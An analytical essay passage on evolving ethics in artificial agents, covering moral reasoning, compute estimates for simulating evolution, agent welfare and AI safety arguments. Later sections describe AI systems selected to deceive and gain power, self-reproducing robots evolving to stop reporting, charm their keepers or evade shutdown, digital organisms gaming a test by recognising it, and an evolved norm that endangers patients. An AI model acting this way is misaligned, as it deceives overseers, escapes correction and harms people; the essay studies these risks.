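Philosophers usually reason about morality using a method that John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. *A pluralist perspective on AI Alignment* describes it in three steps: we collect our intuitions about particular cases, formulate a principle that accounts for them, and apply the principle to similar cases. When a principle and an intuition conflict, we revise one or the other until they agree, at least for now. An evolved norm can enter this process as a principle that nobody had proposed before.

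A hospital's ethics committee might be considering two equally ill patients who need the same operating theatre when somebody brings up the robots' norm.

1. Intuitions: the members agree that neither patient has the stronger claim. They also feel that doctors should discuss each such case individually, because leaving it to a number would be callous.
2. Principle: one member proposes the robots' view that it is bad in itself for two people to be equally well off.
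3. Test: if twins inherit equal sums, this principle counts against leaving them equal, even if the only remedy is to destroy some of one twin's money. The members are far more confident that this would be wrong than they are in the principle, so they reject it.
4. Revision of the principle: another member asks what the norm did for the robots. It stopped equal claimants from getting stuck. She proposes that where equal claims would hold up an urgent decision, people should settle the order beforehand.
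5. Revision of an intuition: for the two patients, this means drawing numbers on arrival, which conflicts with the feeling that doctors should discuss each case. The members learn that the discussions take 20 minutes, that both patients get worse in the meantime, and that the doctors end up guessing. They give up the intuition.
6. Further test: alphabetical order would also satisfy the new principle, but it would put the same people last all their lives. The members add that the order must be random.

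The committee has rejected the robots' value, adopted a rule inspired by it, and changed its mind about how doctors should decide. People drew lots long before robots existed, so the committee could have found the rule without the robots. In a less familiar case, an evolved norm might suggest a principle that the members would never have considered otherwise.

Street's objection still applies, since the members tested their moral judgments against other moral judgments. The robots gave them a suggestion from a population with different biases, not a neutral standard, and the members used human judgments to decide what to make of it.

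### Why deferring to the machines is different

The committee could instead have adopted the norm only because the robots held it, which philosophers call moral deference. Gudmunsen objects that a machine lacks autonomy if it always defers to people, and the same objection would apply to people who always deferred to machines.

We often rightly defer to others about facts. A patient can take a drug her doctor recommends because doctors have a record of success. Go players could copy AlphaGo's moves before they understood them because the program kept winning. But nobody can compile such a record for the robots' moral judgments without already knowing which judgments are right.

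The discussion under the forum essay raised the same question. The author argued that we can learn from a reliable judge without seeing the judge's reasons, as someone might come to believe that vaccines work after learning that most scientists think so. The author was defending the idea that we could learn from the moral beliefs of a creator of the universe, but admitted that a creator, unlike scientists, has no track record. A reader argued that if AI philosophers agreed about ethics, the evidence would be the content of their reasoning, not the fact that they agreed.

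Knowing the reasons for a rule also matters when circumstances change. Suppose a third patient arrives who is far sicker than the other two but has drawn a higher number. A committee that knows its rule is for breaking ties will send that patient in first, while one that was only obeying the robots would have to ask them again. Robots whose norm is stored in network weights might have no reasons to give.

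### A norm for beings that copy themselves

Some evolved norms would be much harder to weigh because people have no experience of the situations they govern. One example is the norm that a redundant copy should delete itself when another copy would gain more than the deleted copy would lose. As outsiders, people can follow the reasoning behind this norm and predict when robots will obey it. They could even settle a dispute between two copies, as a judge who has never married can settle a divorce.

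To become part of human moral experience, the norm would have to guide people's own choices and make them feel guilty when they broke it. Nobody has ever had to decide whether to accept deletion in favor of a copy made that morning. We can imagine it, but our intuitions come from living in one body, where deletion would mean death. The norm may therefore seem to demand suicide, and we would have trouble telling whether that reaction revealed a flaw in the norm or only came from imagining ourselves in the robot's place.

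People and machines could misunderstand each other even if they shared a moral theory. Lu describes someone who believes in strict moral rules but often breaks them to avoid terrible consequences. Other people find this understandable, but an AI might infer that the person was lying about those beliefs or was incapable of living by them. People, in turn, might see the AI's strictness as inflexible, or as a sign that it lacked some moral capacity.

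People could still use parts of a copying morality if those parts were stated more generally. For example, a rule against erasing a robot's last backup could become the principle that destroying something is worse the fewer copies of it remain. Most people would accept this principle when applied to burning the only manuscript of a poem. Applied to killing, however, it would make murder slightly less serious if the victim's memories survived in a detailed diary, which almost everyone would reject. People could therefore adopt the principle for manuscripts without extending it to human lives. The duty of self-deletion has no comparable human case to test it on, so for now people could understand it only as a duty that other beings have.

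## What a full-scale attempt would cost and risk

The experiments so far used small worlds, simple agents or language models already trained on text about ethics. Natural evolution is the only process known to have produced an ethics without an earlier one to copy. An experimenter with unlimited resources might therefore re-run it on a computer, starting with the first nervous systems and continuing until animals evolved that argue about right and wrong. Researchers have estimated how much computing this would take, mostly to forecast when engineers could build human-level AI. They measure computing in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications.

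### Re-running evolution

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, assumed that each of the world's 10¹⁹ insects has 10⁵ neurons, as a fruit fly does. They multiplied the total by ten to allow for other animals, which makes 10²⁵ neurons alive at any time. A very simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 operations per simulated second, and the most detailed models need up to ten billion. They concluded that a computer would have to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year.

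The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much detail matters. Its lower end looks about a thousand times too low. The least computationally demanding models mentioned need one to ten operations per neuron per second, so 10²⁵ neurons running a billion times faster than in nature would need at least 10³⁴ operations per second.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* ("TAI" is transformative AI), instead estimated the total number of operations. She assumed that our average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode worm, whose nervous system performs perhaps 10,000 operations per second, and that about 10²¹ such animals lived at once. Together they would have performed 10²⁵ operations per second. Nervous systems appeared around 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds, which gives a total of about 10⁴¹ operations. Over a year (about 3 × 10⁷ seconds), Shulman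 and Bostrom's estimates come to between 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹ operations, a range that includes Cotra's total.

The largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train xAI's language model Grok 4. Cotra's total of 10⁴¹ is 200 trillion times larger. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, the largest run would reach Cotra's total in about 20 years, but much of the growth has come from buying more chips, so the wait would be far longer on a fixed budget. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that ordinary computers took 6.7 years to become ten times more powerful. At that rate, closing the gap would take about 96 years.

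Both estimates cover only brains. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022) argues that simulated neurons need something to respond to, so the computer must also simulate the world around each animal, just as a program that learns Go needs a board. The game Minecraft needs roughly 5 × 10¹¹ operations per second, while a supercomputer built only to forecast the weather performs 6 × 10¹⁶.

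The more intelligent the agents are, the smaller the share of computing that goes to simulating their world. Suppose 100 animals share a world like Minecraft's. If they are worms, their brains need 10⁶ operations per second in total, and the world needs 500,000 times as much. If they have human brains, which Cotra puts at 10¹⁵ operations per second each, the world adds almost nothing. Her total assumes worm-like animals throughout, so giving every 100 of them such a world would raise it from 10⁴¹ to 5 × 10⁴⁶ operations.

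All these figures are uncertain. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* offers an alternative estimate based on thermodynamics, but advises readers to be sceptical of its results too, because some of the ranges span many factors of ten and their limits are sometimes arbitrary. Cotra herself doubted that evolution was the best guide to what AI would require.

Even the full amount of computing might not be enough. Shulman and Bostrom point out that any species able to ask how hard it is for intelligence to evolve must live on a planet where it did, even if that happens on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. They find that the evolutionary record rules out many, though not all, of the ways intelligence could be that rare. The same problem applies to ethics, since any being that asks how easily a conscience evolves presumably already has one.

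### Shortcuts and what they lose

An experimenter wouldn't have to repeat all the wasteful parts of evolution. Shulman and Bostrom mention cell chemistry, arms races between parasites and immune systems, and mutations that have always been lethal. They say leaving such things out might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but they see no good way to tell which. Cutting Cotra's total by 10 orders of magnitude would leave a job 20,000 times larger than Grok 4's training run, while cutting it by 25 would leave one that a good laptop could finish in a day.

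Some features of a simulation that are unnecessary for evolving intelligence may be necessary for evolving ethics. A free rider is a kind of parasite, and a rule against cheating protects a group somewhat as an immune system protects a body. An experimenter who removed every parasite to save computing time could also remove the reason for norms to evolve.

She could also start with agents that learn as well as a human child, rather than with worms. Cotra estimates that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations from birth to age 32. A population of a thousand such agents would need 10³⁰ operations over a thousand generations.

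Language-model agents would need far less computation. Cotra notes that in a simple network, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per pass. A model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time therefore needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations to produce one token (a word or part of a word). If 1,000 agents per generation each make 1,000 decisions in a lifetime and write 1,000 tokens before each decision, 1,000 generations would take 2 × 10²³ operations.

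| Starting point | Total operations | Compared with Grok 4's training run |
|---|---|---|
| Worm-like animals, with a Minecraft-like world for every 100 | 5 × 10⁴⁶ | 10²⁰ times as large |
| Worm-like animals, brains only | 10⁴¹ | 200 trillion times as large |
| Agents that learn like human children | 10³⁰ | 2,000 times as large |
| Trained language models | 2 × 10²³ | 1/2,500 of the size |

A large laboratory could easily afford the last of these, but human ethics would then enter through every decision the model made. Childlike learners would avoid that problem only if somebody could build them without human text. Cotra suggests that babies may be born with some expectations, for example about what faces look like. They may also be born with the beginnings of sympathy. A designer who copied such tendencies to make the agents learn faster would be giving them part of human morality. Otherwise,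 she would have to wait for evolution to supply a substitute.

### Why simulated evolution runs out of new ideas

More computing time helps only if the population keeps producing new kinds of conduct, and most simulated populations stop doing so. One reason is that the simulated world contains a fixed number of problems. Once the courier robots have settled how to share the charger, selection mainly removes robots that depart from that solution. A population can also get stuck at a mediocre solution because every small change makes things worse, as when the Lausanne robots kept the less useful of their two light signals. Shulman and Bostrom expect human engineers to notice and avoid such traps, but an engineer who steers a population away from one norm also helps choose the norm that replaces it.

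The most promising way to keep evolution going is to make agents adapt to one another. In the early 1990s, Thomas Ray filled a computer's memory with self-copying programs in a system called Tierra. The first program had 80 instructions. Soon, 45-instruction parasites evolved that couldn't copy themselves and used their neighbours' copying code instead. Other programs then evolved to exploit the parasites, followed by programs that could reproduce only in cooperative groups, and cheats that preyed on those groups. Ray had designed none of these strategies. But Tierra didn't keep producing more complex societies, and later runs also tended to level off.

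Researchers call a process open-ended if it never stops producing novelty. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), by Edward Hughes, Michael Dennis and colleagues, defines the term from an observer's point of view. The system's output must keep surprising the observer, but the observer must also be able to learn from it, so that seeing more of the past output makes the next output easier to predict. Television static meets only the first requirement. By this standard, a fleet of agents whose rules changed at random every week wouldn't be open-ended, however strange the rules were.

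In some recent systems, the problems evolve too. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer* (2019), Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley evolved obstacle courses alongside the two-legged walkers that had to cross them. The program kept a new course only if it was neither too easy nor too hard, and tested walkers from one course on others. Some walkers learned to cross difficult courses only because they had first practised on other ones. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) applied a similar idea to programs that write code. It kept an archive of earlier versions, including mediocre ones, and let a language model rewrite any of them. Its best score on a standard programming test rose from 20 to 50 per cent.

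None of these systems has produced anything widely accepted as comparable to the continuing novelty of life on Earth. They are also harder to apply to ethics than to walking. A program can measure how far a walker got, but to determine whether a moral dilemma is too easy or too hard, it would need a way to score answers, which would raise Wallach's dilemma about fitness again. If a language model were used to select interesting dilemmas, its choices would reflect what people have written.

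### Selection and suffering

Selection depends on some agents failing. In every generation, some starve, lose their food to thieves or leave no successors, and large experiments contain many such agents. Waibel and colleagues' test of Hamilton's rule used 400 million simulated robots. In Spronck and Berendsen's world without theft, 1,980 of 2,000 societies died out.

Few people would worry about those agents, which had 33 connection weights or half a dozen rules. An agent with its own ethics would be much more complex, because it would have to represent rules, apply them to new cases and respond to how others fare. People might reasonably wonder whether such an agent could also suffer, so the experiment would become harder to justify as it came closer to succeeding.

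Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024) argue in *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be* that some artificial life could one day deserve as much moral consideration as animals or even people. They don't think being made of software should rule this out. What should count depends on one's ethical theory. A utilitarian looks for pleasure and pain, a defender of individual rights asks whether a being has value in itself, and a follower of Aristotle asks whether it can flourish. The answers can differ. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel discuss a being imagined by the philosopher David Chalmers that thinks and has experiences but never feels pleasure or pain. Deleting a courier robot like that might wrong nobody on the utilitarian view but could still be wrong on the other two.

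They also argue that creating a being can add to our obligations to it. Parents owe their child more than strangers do, partly because they brought it into the world, and artificial agents, like children, never agreed to depend on anyone. It would be terrible for a parent to withhold food from their children to see which of them would share it, and evolutionary experiments raise a similar concern because the creator deliberately makes resources scarce.

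Witkowski and Schwitzgebel recommend that people avoid creating AI systems if it is unclear whether those systems would deserve consideration similar to that of human beings, a policy Schwitzgebel had earlier proposed with Mara Garza. An engineer can follow this policy by building only simple tools, but an experimenter who evolves a population of agents can't follow it so easily. If the population starts with agents that plainly don't matter morally and ends with agents that plainly do, it will probably pass through unclear cases on the way, and nobody has a reliable test for when to stop.

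On the opposing view, there is no reason to stop. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel acknowledge that, on conservative theories of consciousness, artificial systems might never be conscious and so might never merit consideration. The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known argument of this kind in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), where he pointed out that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. By the same reasoning, simulated pain would hurt nobody. This reasoning is persuasive only if pain is like rain rather than like calculation, because a simulated calculation is a real calculation. Philosophers still disagree about whether pain depends on a particular kind of matter or of processing.

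Bryson's objection doesn't depend on consciousness. In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* (2018), where she defines ethics as what maintains a society, she argues that whether machines have moral claims on us is partly our choice, because we design both the machines and our moral rules. She concludes that people shouldn't build machines they would owe anything to. Bryson disagrees with Witkowski and Schwitzgebel about what artificial agents could be owed, but both positions count against evolving agents with a rich moral life unless there is a very good reason.

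Even a tiny risk of suffering matters when there are many agents. If an experimenter thinks each of her agents has a one-in-a-million chance of being able to suffer, and she runs 400 million of them, the expected number that can suffer is 400. That average is misleading, however, because the agents share a design. Probably none of them can suffer, but there is a small chance that nearly all of them can.

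She could make selection gentler. Selection only requires that the losers leave fewer successors, so the program could move them to a comfortable world instead of starving them. With 1,000 agents in each of 1,000 generations, keeping every agent running to the end would take about 500 times as much computing as the experiment alone. Saving the losers and switching them off would take little computing, but it is unclear how a pause with no planned end differs from death. A comfortable world might also change the result, since agents that always have a refuge have less reason to care about being robbed or abandoned.

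### Hendrycks on selection outside the laboratory

An experimenter whose robots shared chargers well might want to put them to work. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, gives a general reason for caution about doing so. Hendrycks argues that AI systems already meet the conditions for natural selection, because developers produce different versions, build new ones from old ones and drop those that do badly. He expects competition between companies and between armies to favour systems that replace human workers, deceive others and gain power. He calls such systems selfish because they promote their own spread at others' expense, whether or not they feel greed.

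Nowak's conditions for cooperation show why helping people might not survive this process. People and robots share no heritable traits, so kin selection would not favour robots that help people. Direct reciprocity could, but only while people can help in return. Suppose a robot gives up one delivery to help a porter and has a 90 per cent chance of dealing with the same porter again. Under Nowak's condition, selection favours helping only if the porter's help in return is worth more than about 1.1 deliveries. If the robots become better than porters at everything, that help may be worth less each year until it falls below this threshold.

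Dogs are a good counterexample to the general claim. People turned wolves into animals that usually protect their owners by controlling which ones bred. Developers likewise decide which AI systems to copy, and they have good commercial reasons to drop one that harms customers. But breeders can select only for what they notice, so a system that hides its faults may be selected as readily as one that has none. A company racing its rivals may also keep a risky system because it is profitable. Hendrycks's argument is therefore strongest where AI systems can copy themselves or where competition keeps developers from rejecting risky systems. He doesn't regard the outcome as inevitable, and he recommends designing AI systems' motives carefully, limiting what they can do, and building institutions that reward cooperation.

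### Robots that build their own successors

Physical robots that reproduce would weaken the breeder's control further. Eiben, Ellers and colleagues, in *Robot Evolution* (2021), describe facilities in which 3D printers and robot arms build new robots from inherited designs. They call this second-order engineering, because people design the evolutionary process that designs the robots. Such robots could adapt to mines, damaged nuclear plants or other planets, where engineers can't easily go.

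They expect harm to come from animal-level abilities, without superhuman intelligence. Robots could multiply like locusts and use up energy or materials. They could evolve harmful ways of doing a useful job, such as collecting stones by taking houses apart. They might even come to run people's lives, as parents do for children, which would reduce human freedom even if nobody got hurt.

As their main safeguard, Eiben and colleagues propose a reproduction centre, the only place where new robots can be built. If every robot could build one copy of itself a week, a single robot would have over four thousand trillion descendants after a year, as long as materials lasted. A centre that built ten a day would produce 3,650 in the same year. Staff could also test each new robot and shut the centre down in an emergency.

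Robots would tend to evolve ways around these controls. They might stop reporting what they do or, less probably, find another way to reproduce. They might also evolve big eyes and pleasant sounds that make their keepers too fond of them to press the switch. Eiben and colleagues add that this reluctance might be justified, because robots that reproduce and evolve could count as a form of life, and ending their evolution might then be closer to killing than to turning off a machine.

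Even if the robots started with good values, their descendants could lose them. If one copy in a thousand lost a value by chance, only about 37 per cent of lineages would still have it after 1,000 generations, even without selection against it. Checks that caught 99 per cent of these losses in newborn robots would raise that figure to about 99 per cent. But the checks would also favour robots that passed without having the value, as Ofria's digital organisms passed his test by slowing down whenever they recognised the test.

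### Good neighbours to one another

Even if the controls worked and the fleet kept its norms perfectly, those norms would still have evolved to solve problems among robots. In the simulated hospital, where no patient depends on a power socket, the robots might develop a duty to rescue any robot whose battery is about to fail, and punish robots that don't help. In a real hospital, a robot following this duty exactly could unplug a patient's ventilator to free a socket for the failing robot.

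The experimenter could add patients to the simulation, which would prevent the accidents she anticipated. But the patients' protection would then come from her model of them rather than from anything the robots had learned about people. If the simulated patients could never reward or punish a robot, selection would favor protecting them only if she built that protection into the score.

People can still learn from the robots while keeping them in the simulation. They can write down a norm that the robots evolved and have a committee accept or reject it.

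### The Emergent Machine Ethics programme

The researchers behind Emergent Machine Ethics, the programme featured in the January 2026 workshop, think people won't be able to keep AI under control indefinitely. They argue that human supervisors can't keep up with systems whose abilities grow much faster than their own, that values fixed in advance can't follow changes in what people value, and that nobody can reliably control what many advanced systems do when they interact. They hope instead for what they call co-creative ethics, norms that people and AI systems form together and that help them live side by side.

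The programme has three research pillars:

- Ethics Emergence Dynamics studies how norms arise among different kinds of intelligence. One aim is to find the conditions under which co-creative ethics would be evolutionarily stable.
- The Inter-Intelligence Evaluation System would let people and AI systems judge one another's conduct, instead of relying on one central supervisor. It would also support AI systems in refusing to help with weapons or malicious software.
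- Human Co-creation Groundwork would give AI systems their first values, using existing methods such as imitation of people. Later, AI systems would also point out inconsistencies in human ethics.

*Report on the First International Workshop on Emergent Machine Ethics* describes the programme's first pillar as scientific and neutral about values. Part of this work is comparing the rules that life on Earth would develop with those of AI-type life, which might be immortal and able to expand its own abilities. The programme's researchers acknowledge that they hope for convergence on good norms but do not predict it, that societies of AI systems could settle into harmful patterns, and that the framework is still mostly theoretical.

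Advanced AI is hard to control, but it doesn't follow that norms which emerge by themselves would treat people any better. If an AI system is too complex for people to supervise, they may also be unable to tell whether its ethics includes concern for them. Asking other AI systems to judge it helps only if those systems care about people.

Another objection is that the groundwork uses the same training methods that the programme's researchers consider inadequate for lasting control. They reply that they use these methods only to set a starting point, and that they explain the reasons for values instead of simply imposing them. The reply makes sense, but it relies heavily on the starting point, which selection can erase.

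Elizaveta Tennant also raised doubts in an invited talk at the workshop. According to Yamakawa and colleagues, she argued that learning alone is not enough for machine morality, because a system may imitate good behaviour without understanding what is at stake. Her approach combines learning with formal rules that people can check.

Inoue's *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence* compares three possible futures using Aristotle's classification of governments. In the first, a single AI system rules; in the second, a few compete; and in the third, people, companies and many AI systems form an interdependent ecosystem. Inoue considers the ecosystem the most promising because its members would have to take one another's interests into account. But it could decline into something like mob rule if members grabbed short-term gains, used up shared resources or passed on one another's errors.

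The ecosystem's advantage depends on AI systems continuing to need people. Inoue expects these systems to protect a network whose collapse would threaten their own goals, but that may not give them a reason to keep people in it. Hendrycks's worry applies fully here. Research under the first pillar could test it by making one group in a simulated society gradually less useful to the others and recording when the others stop protecting that group.

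### When would an evolved AI be a good successor?

Some people might accept a future run by machines if the machines were good enough. In *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018), Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want), asked which AI systems would be good successors. He meant systems that we could reasonably hand the future over to even though their values weren't ours.

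He separated this from the question of whether an AI deserves moral consideration. A fleet of robots might be able to suffer, which would make hurting them wrong, but want nothing except corridor tiles in a certain pattern. People would then owe the robots kindness but have no reason to hand them the world. Christiano warned that people could overlook this difference because they sympathise easily with anything that seems to have feelings, and that a handover might be impossible to reverse.

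He thought that some AI systems might nevertheless qualify, and evolved ones are among the candidates. He suggested, roughly, looking for simulated creatures that would hand over their own world to creatures like us if our positions were reversed. The idea is appealing as a version of the golden rule, because if many civilisations faced this choice, each might do better if they all trusted those that would trust others.

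To test the courier robots, an experimenter would have to wait until the fleet could run its own simulations, and then see how it treated the creatures it evolved in them. The robots must not suspect a test, or they might behave well only until they were released. The experimenter would also be creating two populations, the robots and their creatures, that might be able to suffer. A fleet that passed would have shown concern for creatures that could neither repay nor punish it, and selection is least likely to preserve that kind of concern.
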